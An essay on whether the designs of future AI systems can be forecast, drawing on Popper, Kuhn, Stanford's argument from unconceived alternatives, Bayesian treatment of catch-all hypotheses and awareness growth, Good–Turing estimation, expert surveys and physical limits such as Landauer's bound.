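Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper gets his conclusion from a definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that we do not have now, of course we do not have it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's logic does not show that people will learn anything important that we have not foreseen.

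The objection is correct, although it weakens Popper's argument less than it might seem to. The article itself accepts that unforeseen knowledge will probably keep shaping history, as it has in the past. That is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge, based on experience. So anyone who says that nobody can foresee *how* future AI will work, because it will depend on new ideas, is already predicting, fairly confidently, that new ideas will come.

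Mises Wire also argues that we can know some future developments without knowing others. For example, capitalism might be doomed whatever people learn. The obvious objection is that Malthus thought the same about his own conclusion. A forecaster who makes such a claim has to show that no discovery could upset it, which is possible for some claims about physical limits but very difficult for claims about what people will manage to do.

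McDonough thinks Popper's case succeeds against Marx, who claimed to derive a fixed sequence of stages from a scientific law, but fails against Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive sense of how civilisations rise and decline. This does not make Spengler's method a good one. In AI, the forecasts most like Marx's set out a necessary order of development, such as Hans Moravec's sequence of animal-like robots. Language models developed by a different route because people discovered something that his sequence did not include.

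Popper himself accepted predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions", and gave economic theories as an example. A scaling law is another, since it estimates how far a network's errors will fall if developers give it more data and computation. It can be accurate for years, but only while developers keep using the kind of network it describes. Other writers have tried to separate forecasts that depend on new knowledge from those that don't, such as a forecast of next winter's electricity demand, which doesn't depend on new discoveries in physics. Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, cited in Macdonald's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), defended social prediction in 1975 by distinguishing types of future knowledge.

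### Predicting what an invention will do

MacIntyre discussed a case that weakens his own conclusion about the wheel. A chess player and an identical twin always make the same moves in endgames. The player is hesitating between moving the knight and moving the bishop when someone mentions that the twin faced the same position yesterday. The player can now predict "I will make the move my brother made" without knowing which piece that will be. MacIntyre concluded that people cannot predict an undecided choice under the descriptions they are deciding between, such as "knight" or "bishop". He did not extend this to inventions, but it fits them well. Someone in the Stone Age who could not describe a wheel could still have predicted that people would find a way for two of them to move a load that took ten.

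Something similar happened with computability, the concept that an engineer of 1930 lacked. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any statement of logic was valid. That same year the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that there was "of course" no such procedure for mathematics, since it would put mathematicians out of work. Church and Turing proved him right eight years later, but in 1928 nobody had a precise definition of a mechanical procedure. A careful reader could have noticed that a proof would need one, and so could have identified the missing concept by what it was needed for. But nobody seems to have foreseen that the same concept would lead to the general-purpose computer.

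H. G. Wells came closer to forecasting a technology. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), aircraft destroy cities with "atomic bombs." Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on radium, which scientists already knew to release far more energy, gram for gram, than any chemical reaction. That gave him a reason to expect a weapon of enormous power, so his forecast was more than the mere foretelling that MacIntyre set aside. He got the mechanism wrong. His bombs contain an invented element, Carolinum, that goes on exploding with a half-life of seventeen days, and he had no idea of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, which physicists had not yet discovered. The United States used the real weapon in 1945, but Wells had set his war in 1956, and in a later preface he said that even 2056 might be a suitable date for the release of atomic energy.

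Wells therefore correctly predicted the weapon and its effect, but he treated the date casually and was wrong about how it would work. His forecast is an example chosen because it succeeded, and better-informed people disagreed with him. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, thought of the chain reaction within days of reading about Rutherford's remark. A published forecast can evidently help bring about what it describes, but it can also prevent it. McDonough points out that Marx's account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a guide to repairing them.

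Mises Wire notes that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century also expected television without understanding how to build a set. All these forecasts used functions that people could already name: moving a load, deciding a question, destroying a city, seeing at a distance. But a new function, like a new mechanism, may require a new concept. For example, writing software is among the most valuable abilities of current AI systems, and nobody could have forecast it before software existed.

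MacIntyre's argument also leaves some room for forecasting when discoveries will happen. He accepted that historians can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period, even though nobody could have predicted any particular one. He mentioned research on this going back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. A steady rate of discovery would give some idea of how long to wait for the next one. But it is a poor guide to rare events, and AI has had only a few paradigm changes from which to estimate a rate.

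### Describing a new idea in old words

Besides lacking a concept, a forecaster may have concepts that don't fit the new theory. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, raised this difficulty in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists on two sides of a revolution can use the same word to mean different things, so that no exact translation exists. For example, an object's mass in Newton's physics stays the same however fast it moves, while mass in Einstein's can be converted into energy, and Kuhn denied that the two terms referred to the same quantity. He later narrowed his claim, arguing that only a small group of terms, defined in relation to one another, resists translation, and that a historian can still learn to use them, much as one learns a foreign language.

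Donald Davidson, another philosopher, replied in 1974 that Kuhn explains the old theories in modern English, so they can't be wholly untranslatable. Others replied that even if the meaning of a term changes, the thing it refers to may not. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist, believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, and he named one gas "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston doesn't exist, but when Priestley described how it felt to breathe this gas, he was talking about oxygen and, as Philip Kitcher argued in 1978, what he said could be true.

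Hartry Field (1973) showed how a term can partly survive. He thought that Newton's word "mass" stood partly for each of two quantities that later physicists separated: rest mass, *m*, and relativistic mass, *m*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The two are equal when the object is at rest and differ by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light. A statement of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, but if it is true on only one, there may be no fact about whether he was right.

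Today's vocabulary for AI could split in the same way. If a future system never stops learning, "the computation used to train it" might mean all the computation used before its release or all the computation used so far. A forecast that training will take more than a given amount of computation counts as true if it is true on both readings. But if Kuhn is right, some of our questions may have no good answer. "How many parameters does it have?" has a good answer only if the system has a fixed list of adjustable numbers, and "how many copies are running?" has one only if we can tell where one system ends and another begins.

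The replies to Kuhn help a historian more than a forecaster. We know that "dephlogisticated air" referred to something and "phlogiston" didn't because we can compare them with modern chemistry. Priestley lacked that comparison, and both seemed equally real to him. A forecaster may well make true statements about a future design in present-day terms without knowing which of those terms will last. Terms for what people can observe from outside, such as a system's energy use or its success at a stated task, are safer than terms for its internal parts.

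### Vingean uncertainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name "Vingean uncertainty" for situations where people can predict a result better than the steps leading to it. He named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its main example. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not do that, but they knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident about how the game would end than about the next move.

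The entry makes this precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are then the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses the move that it estimates gives it the best chance of winning. If it plays something you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized, and your prospects are worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

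Someone could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the related entry *Vinge's Principle*. But this would be running Deep Blue very slowly, which resembles predicting a discovery by making it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI design if, like a move, it is chosen by someone with a known aim and a good record of achieving it. AI companies want models that do better on certain tests at an acceptable cost, and they compare many designs before adopting one. An outsider can therefore expect a company's next design to score better without knowing what it is. If a leading company drops a familiar method for one the outsider thought unpromising, the outsider should probably think better of the new method rather than decide that the company is more likely to fail.

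But the analogy fails in one important respect, because a strong chess player only needs to beat a weaker one, while researchers have to find something that works, which may not exist or may be out of reach for decades. Engineers have long looked for a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and their skill does not guarantee that there is one. The engineers of Japan's Fifth Generation project were also able and had a clear aim, but they did not achieve it. Ability also has to be judged by results. Garry Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by four points to two in 1996, so a bet on the machine that year would have lost.

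Arbital describes people who build an AI successor and must approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. A forecaster considering a design that nobody has conceived knows neither the design nor what it will do. People would face both problems if AI systems took over the search for new designs. Genewein and colleagues include architectures, training methods and chips among the things that AI may improve for its successors. If such a system had repeatedly beaten human designers, people would have good reason to expect its next design to do well on whatever measure it was using, but little hope of predicting how the design would work. The measure might also fail to capture what they wanted.

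### What "near impossible" covers

Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is near impossible to predict the "conceptual and technological changes" brought by true paradigm shifts, "and their impacts". Of the four questions about a future design, the first phrase covers how it will work, and "impacts" covers what it will be able to do and what would follow from that. The conclusion does not cover whether a shift will come. They expect a ceiling to come first, but the date of the ceiling is uncertain too. A shift can also happen without a ceiling. Transformers displaced recurrent networks in translation soon after 2017, although the recurrent systems had been improving quickly until then.

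The philosophical arguments support the verdict much better for mechanisms that need a radically new concept than for impacts. Wells predicted the main effect of a weapon even though he had its mechanism wrong, and Genewein and colleagues make some guesses about what a new paradigm might do. They also recommend research into limits of superintelligence that would apply under any paradigm, which makes sense only if we can study some facts about what a future system can do before anyone knows its design.

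"Near impossible" also covers two different difficulties. If the next design needs a concept that nobody has yet, even an expert can't fully describe it in advance. If it is an untried combination of known parts, as language models largely were, someone could describe it today but would have trouble picking it out from the many other possible combinations. More knowledge and more experiments would improve their chances of picking the right one.

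## How likely is it that a decisive future design has not been thought of?

A design is decisive if the leading AI systems of some future date will depend on it. It may be possible to estimate the chance that a design no one has thought of will be decisive, even though no one can describe it yet. Philosophers of science have long debated the similar question of whether anyone has yet thought of the theories that will replace today's best ones.

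### Stanford's new induction

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives even to their most successful theories. He points out that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of fundamentally different theories, even when the evidence of the time already supported those theories reasonably well. Later scientists thought of them and adopted them. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) restates this argument from his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

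His most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century research on heredity. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (Muntean, 2022) lists the theories of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. All three tried to explain how parents pass on traits, and none of them thought of gene regulation, which later biologists accepted.

Such failures matter most when scientists reason by elimination, ruling out every explanation but one. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five suspects must be the killer and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty, but only if nobody else was in the house. He sets out the argument, which Stanford calls the "new induction", in three steps:

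1. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
2. So present scientists fail to think of alternatives to theirs.
3. So we should not believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on ruling out the alternatives.

An older argument, the pessimistic induction, is based on the record of past theories rather than past scientists. Most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. A defender of modern science can reply that today's theories are more precise and better tested. To answer Stanford, the defender would also have to show that today's scientists are better than Newton and Darwin at thinking of every serious possibility.

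AI forecasters reason by elimination too. If they list the known rivals of the current design, find each one unpromising and conclude that the current design will last, they are assuming that the list is complete.

### Objections to the induction

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that this history gives no evidence that current theories are likely to have plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of. In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, he argues that the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing good alternatives when they exist, not that any exist in a particular field today.

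Suppose you start with a 50% chance that a better alternative exists, and you think people would miss it nine times out of ten. If nobody has found one so far, the chance that it exists is now (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47%. Because people would probably miss the alternative even if it existed, their failure to find one hardly lowers the estimate. It doesn't raise the estimate either, so the result depends almost entirely on the initial 50%.

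Ruhmkorff also says that evidence against unconceived alternatives would require a science to remain stable for a long time while people tried hard to overturn it, with money available for unpopular approaches. He thinks this might take generations. There is little evidence of this kind in AI yet, because developers are still adding major parts to the current design.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists miss alternatives but asks why it should matter. He calls the argument "something of a novel red herring", because parts of a theory can survive its replacement. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed it had a negative charge, which they could use to control electrons in experiments. He proposes trusting the parts of a theory that allow this kind of detailed control.

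If he is right, an unconceived AI design would not make everything we know about AI obsolete. For example, researchers trained recurrent networks by making small corrections to their weights, and they train transformers the same way. Stanford replies that people can tell only afterwards which parts of their knowledge have survived. That was largely true of AI in 2010, when many researchers would have expected support vector machines to outlast neural networks.

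Magnus takes a middle position. He thinks the argument works case by case but cannot show that most of science is unreliable. In 1785, for example, all the available observations were compatible with special relativity, which nobody had thought of. But they gave no one a reason to take it seriously, so physicists were right to prefer Newton's mechanics. He also doubts that anyone could work out a general failure rate, such as 90%, and apply it to a new case, because the reasons for overlooking alternatives vary so much between fields. If he is right, forecasters cannot simply apply a rate from biology or physics to AI.

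He does give a reason to expect that any active science has alternatives no one has thought of. Scientists make progress by accepting a shared framework and working out its details, and they would get little done if they first had to survey every possibility. This seems true of AI research, where thousands of people are working to improve one design.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber suggest that large modern communities may find alternatives that individuals miss. Stanford replies that science has become more conservative as it has grown, because professional scientists depend on colleagues for jobs and grants, while the wealthy amateurs who came before them could study what they liked. He cites a 1977 experiment in which reviewers gave higher ratings to papers that agreed with their presumed views. He also mentions Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities,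 in which sharing information more freely produced agreement sooner but made the community more likely to settle on a mistaken view.

AI research fits neither side's description very well. A company can fund an unusual project without outside reviewers' approval. But few organisations can afford to test a new design at the scale of the leading models. Results also spread quickly through the field, as they did in the Zollman communities that tended to agree too early.

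### From theories to designs

Stanford's argument is about theories, which are meant to be true. *Extending the argument from unconceived alternatives* (2016) applies it to methods and instruments as well. An AI design is closer to a method or instrument than to a theory, because it only has to work.

The possibility of a better, unconceived design gives us reason to doubt that current systems will stay ahead, but not to doubt what they can do. If Einstein's theory of gravity is correct, Newton's is strictly false, whereas recurrent networks kept working exactly as before when transformers displaced them.

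A better design can be decisive only if someone finds it, it runs on hardware that people can build, and it beats the current design, which keeps improving, by enough to justify switching. Even if a better design certainly exists, if each of these conditions independently had a 60% chance of being met by 2040, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22%.

In other respects, a new design can succeed more easily than a new theory. At most one of several incompatible theories can be true, but many different designs could do the same job. People can also adopt a design without understanding why it works.

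The likelihood depends heavily on how soon the design arrives. Past advances in AI, from speech recognition to GPT-3, came 3 to 25 years after their main algorithms. If similar delays continue, the design that leads the field in 2028 almost certainly rests on ideas that someone has already had, but the one that leads in 2050 may not. AI systems that do much of the research could shorten the delay considerably.

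Neural networks were a known but neglected idea when they took over from symbolic programs, but the transformer's particular arrangement of attention was new in 2017. The more detail we require in a description of the next design, the more likely it is that nobody has yet thought of some essential part of it.

### The catch-all

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the most capable AI systems of 2040 will use a scaled-up version of the current design, a 25% chance that they will use a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs, and a 15% chance that they will use "something else". Philosophers call this last category the *catch-all*. It includes known ideas that the forecaster did not list, such as neuromorphic chips, as well as ideas that nobody has had, so the chance of an unconceived design is only part of the 15%.

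Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, makes it hard to do without a catch-all. When a Bayesian learns some evidence *E*, the new probability of a hypothesis *H* is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*),

where P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence if *H* is true. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains the difficulty. If the hypotheses on the list already add up to 100%, a new one has to start at zero. The formula then multiplies by zero, so no evidence can ever raise its probability. Physicists who had left no room for an unknown theory could never have come to believe Einstein's.

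Abner Shimony, who introduced the catch-all in 1970, and Wesley Salmon, who discussed it in 1990, nevertheless thought that it should not have a probability. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces the problem to the link between a hypothesis and the evidence. Suppose next year's models use ten times as much computation and are hardly any better. That would be surprising if the current design is going to lead in 2040, so it counts against that hypothesis. But nobody knows whether it would be surprising if "something else" is going to lead, because that depends on what the something else is.

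Salmon called this the "utter intractability" of the catch-all and advised scientists to compare only the theories they have. Shimony proposed that each investigation should calculate probabilities within its own limited set of possibilities. Under either approach, the forecaster could still say that the current design is 2.4 times as likely as hybrids (60/25), but not how likely either is overall.

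De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a hypothesis without knowing its content. In her example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry is about to unwrap a book. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient can conclude that the book is probably neither, without any idea of what it might be. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories later failed may have good reason to expect that an unknown theory will replace their own.

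She adds that it can be just as difficult to assign probabilities to familiar hypotheses. A person with no training in physics who hears that the two leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither better than "something else". Experts who understand two theories well may still be unable to tell which one the evidence favours. If difficulty were a reason to refuse to assign a probability, we would have to refuse for many ordinary hypotheses too.

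Her reply makes a convincing case that the catch-all can have a probability, but it helps less with updating that probability. A history of replaced designs is a reason to start nearer 15% than 1%, but it gives much less guidance on whether one disappointing year should raise the figure to 20% or 40%.

The starting figure matters because it limits how confident anyone can become by eliminating rivals. In the model in Ruhmkorff's cathedral paper, when evidence counts against one hypothesis, the others gain its lost probability in proportion to their own. If the forecaster rules out hybrids and learns nothing about the catch-all, the current design rises to 60/(60 + 15), or 80%, and the catch-all to 20%. If Stanford is right, there is probably at least one unconceived rival as good as the current design, so the catch-all and the current design should start about equal. If they start at 40%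 each, with 20% for hybrids, ruling out hybrids raises each to 50%, and no amount of evidence against the known rivals can raise the current design above that.

Romanovskiy prefers to leave the catch-all's probability indefinite, following a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, and denies that every list must have a catch-all. A forecaster could instead give the catch-all a range, such as 5% to 30%. If the ratio of 60 to 25 stays the same, the current design's probability then ranges from about 67% to 49%. For an AI forecast, giving a range is more useful than saying nothing about the catch-all and more honest than giving it exactly 15%.

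### When a new design appears

Now suppose someone proposes a design that was not on the list, and the forecaster thinks it has a 10% chance of leading in 2040. Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not considered before. Bayes's formula does not cover awareness growth, because it starts from probabilities the forecaster already has.

The simplest response takes the 10% out of the catch-all and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The philosopher of science John Earman called this "shaving off". A forecaster without a catch-all has to take the 10% from the listed designs. That forecaster's two listed designs start at 70.6% (60/85) and 29.4% (25/85), and each loses a tenth of its probability.

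| | Current design, scaled up | Hybrids | New design | Catch-all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With a catch-all, before | 60 | 25 | – | 15 |
| With a catch-all, after | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Without a catch-all, before | 70.6 | 29.4 | – | – |
| Without a catch-all, after | 63.5 | 26.5 | 10 | – |
| With the catch-all refilled | 52.9 | 22.1 | 10 | 15 |

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* suggests that finding one unconceived rival does not rule out others, and may even be a reason to expect them. A forecaster who agrees should not let the catch-all shrink to 5%. In the last row it therefore returns to 15%, and the difference is taken from the probabilities of the two old designs.

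In every row the current design remains 2.4 times as likely as hybrids. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general rule in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it precisely. If *A* and *B* are two incompatible possibilities that a person already considered, and P⁺ is the person's probability after awareness grows, then

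P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*).

The rule seems sensible because merely thinking of a third option should not usually change how two old ones compare. It covers only basic possibilities, not those defined by negation, such as "none of the above", so the probability of this catch-all may shrink relative to the others.

Steele and Stefánsson show that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change how likely you think the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, because it removes your reason for suspicion.

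They also give an example from physics. After Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists had reason to change their relative confidence in two older possibilities: that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, and that it doesn't. In a third example, you are wondering whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, and you realise for the first time that foreign films differ in how difficult their language is. You think the owner prefers simple films and that thrillers use simpler language, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. Here you have divided the old possibilities more finely without adding a new kind of film.

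The same thing can happen with AI designs. Suppose the forecaster gave hybrids 25% mainly because current models make mistakes in long calculations, and symbolic parts seemed to be the only fix. Then someone describes a new kind of network that would calculate exactly without symbolic parts. Nobody has built it, but it may be another way to fix the mistakes, so the main argument for hybrids is weaker. The forecaster might reasonably revise the probabilities to 70% for the current design, 15% for hybrids, 10% for the new design and 5% for the catch-all. The current design is now about 4.7 times as likely as hybrids, up from 2.4.

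A defender of the rule can say that the forecaster first became aware of the new design, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step artificial, since no new evidence arrived between the two. On either description, forecasters should review the reasons for their old estimates after a surprise, because giving the new design a share of the probability may not be enough.

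### Expecting surprises

People can expect awareness growth without knowing what they will become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue that this is an ordinary part of good reasoning. They point out that early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect because it was beyond the science of their time. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal did not know that avoiding greenhouse gas emissions was one of the best reasons for their choice. Even supporters of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight admit that science cannot predict all the consequences, so someone considering such a plan has good reason to expect surprises that nobody can list.

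This is compatible with Popper's argument, which rules out knowing what future discoveries will be but not expecting that there will be some. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an actual surprise can change a person's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, but they argue that expecting a surprise has much more regular effects, which require only modest changes to standard Bayesian theory.

They disagree with de Canson about how to represent this. She holds that the catch-all was there from the start and that a discovery divides it into smaller parts, just as 15% became 10% and 5%. They hold that a discovery replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one. As she notes, however, they allow people who expect awareness growth to have a "subjective catch-all", provided that it is not taken to cover every possibility. An AI forecaster could therefore follow either theory and still reserve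 some probability for designs no one has thought of, though neither theory specifies how much.

### Counting types not yet seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who both later made forecasts about AI, developed it while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, give its simplest result. The chance that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen is roughly

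*n*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. To see why, take one observation out of the sample and check whether its type still appears among the rest. It will be missing only if it appeared just once. So *n*₁/*N* is the share of observations that would have been new if all the others had come first.

Their example uses patterns of consonants and weak vowels in recorded English speech. The sample contained 30,902 patterns, and 120 types appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next pattern is of a type missing from the sample is therefore 120/30,902, or 0.39%, which is about 39 of the next 10,000 patterns.

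For AI, the observations could be past changes of method. The table below sorts twelve well-known changes into types, first using narrow types and then broad ones. Backpropagation is the standard way of working out how to correct a network's weights, hidden Markov models are probability models once common in speech recognition, and LSTM networks are recurrent networks with a longer memory.

| Narrow type | Changes of method | Broad type |
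|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Convolutional networks, LSTM networks, transformers | Architecture |
| Pretraining | Layer-by-layer pretraining, next-word prediction on web text | Learning |
| Reinforcement | Self-play at backgammon, human feedback | Learning |
| Error correction | Backpropagation | Learning |
| Probability models | Hidden Markov models | Learning |
| Finding boundaries | Support vector machines | Learning |
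| Hand-written rules | Expert systems | Rules |
| Chips | Graphics processors | Hardware |

Five of the eight narrow types have only one entry, so the estimated chance that the next change will be of a new type is 5/12, or 42%. If the same history is sorted into four broad types, only two of them, rules and hardware, have a single entry, and the estimate falls to 2/12, or 17%. Even combining hidden Markov models and support vector machines into one narrow type, "statistical methods", would lower the first estimate from 5/12 to 3/12.

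The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a different rule in 1838. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains it with an urn that holds one black ball and one coloured ball for each of the *t* types that people know at the start. You draw a ball at random and put it back. If it was coloured, you add another of the same colour, and if it was black, you add a ball of an entirely new colour. After *N* draws the urn holds *N* + *t* + 1 balls, only one of them black, so the chance that the next draw brings a new type is

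1 / (*N* + *t* + 1).

With twelve past changes and no types known at the start, De Morgan's rule gives 1/13, or about 8%. The rule looks arbitrary, and De Morgan did not properly justify it, but Zabell uses work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman to show that it follows from a natural way of representing ignorance about how common the types are when nobody has a list of them.

The 8% still assumes that the black ball has the same weight as a coloured one. If its weight is θ instead, and *t* is zero, the chance of a new type after *N* draws is θ/(*N* + θ). The expected number of types is the sum of these chances over the first twelve draws. With θ = 1 this is only about three, but the table's columns contain eight and four. Matching the eight types requires a θ of about 9.3, which raises the chance of a new type on the next draw to 44%. Matching the four requires a θ of about 1.7, which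 gives 12%. With these weights, De Morgan's rule roughly agrees with the Good–Turing estimates, and the result again depends mostly on whether types are defined narrowly or broadly.

Both methods also make assumptions that are false of AI. Gale and Sampson explain that theirs treats each observation as an independent draw with fixed probabilities, like the throw of a die. Zabell's account assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. But changes in AI build on one another, and researchers look for methods that nobody has tried. The twelve examples are also famous successes, and another historian would choose different ones.

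Even a sound estimate would measure something slightly different, because a new type of change may not be decisive, and people may already have thought of it. Graphics processors, for example, were the first entry of their type in the table, but video-game players had been using them for years. The methods also give a chance per change, not per year. They are most useful as a check on extreme confidence. Anyone who gives only a 1% chance that the next change will be of a new type should be able to explain why it will be so unlike the last twelve.

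### What AI experts expect

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask whether the current design will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The best-known recent result comes from a survey accompanying AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies.

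People at the companies that train the largest models might have answered differently, though they also have more reason to be optimistic. The timing also matters, because the report appeared in March 2025, only six months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Respondents also had to decide what "scaling up current approaches" meant. Someone who expects today's networks to succeed once they have better memory and continual learning could reasonably answer either way.

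By contrast, when Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI in 2023 and 2024, many expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some additions. A smaller group thought it would need larger breakthroughs. The sample was small and consisted of people who worry about AI risk, many of whom take rapid progress seriously. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before reasoning models.

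*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report for the research organisation RAND, reviews published forecasts and arguments about the disagreement. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The report divides opinion about AI's abilities into two main camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computation, incremental improvements and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs significant new ideas, and their forecasts for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

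The maximalists point out that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to stop. Their opponents reply that language models lack an adequate model of the world, reason unreliably on unfamiliar problems and may run out of human writing to learn from. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version of this view, in which current systems cannot even invent the design that would replace them. The two camps would then also disagree about how soon unconceived designs will arrive, since AI systems that can do original research may find them quickly, but otherwise people will have to find them at the usual pace.

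People can doubt the current design and still think that its successor is already a known idea. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would be symbolic. Those respondents have a known kind of successor in mind. So does the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of language models. He has published a design that learns to predict abstract features of what it observes instead of the next word.

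The forecaster who started with 60%, 25% and 15% gives a 40% chance that something other than the current design will lead in 2040, but only 15% to designs that are not on the list. If two thirds of that 15% belongs to known ideas that the forecaster left out, the chance of a design that nobody has thought of is 5%. Another forecaster could be equally doubtful about the current design and put the whole 40% on designs that nobody has thought of. Both would give the same answer if asked only about the current design. To tell them apart, a survey would also need a question about whether they think someone has already published the successor's central idea.

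## What can be known about an AI system without knowing its design?

Even if the next leading AI design is one that nobody has thought of yet, we can still say a few things about it. For example, it will not send signals faster than light. A claim meant to hold for AI systems of any design is *design-independent*. Researchers have derived such claims from physics and mathematics, theories of an ideal agent, engineering calculations, and reasoning about what almost any goal would require. The best-supported claims tend to be the least informative, because a limit on every possible machine is seldom enough to predict what a particular machine will do.

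### Limits from physics

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A stored bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. This lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, the memory therefore has to give off heat of at least

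*kT* ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this limit in a 2012 experiment with a microscopic bead held by a laser.

Today's hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times that minimum at room temperature. One operation erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the gap is still a factor of 250,000. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by recording its steps and later undoing them. Under Landauer's limit, a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. But nobody knows how many erasures a task such as designing a new drug takes, so this figure is little help in predicting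 what an AI system could do.

Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including the speed of light and the time that real-world experiments take. A message takes at least 42 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and a two-gigahertz processor completes about 85 million cycles in that time. An AI system spread around the planet therefore could not coordinate its parts as closely as one in a single building. The researchers concede that it is hard to infer from such limits whether a superintelligent system could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

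### What mathematics rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever, so H would be wrong about D in both cases.

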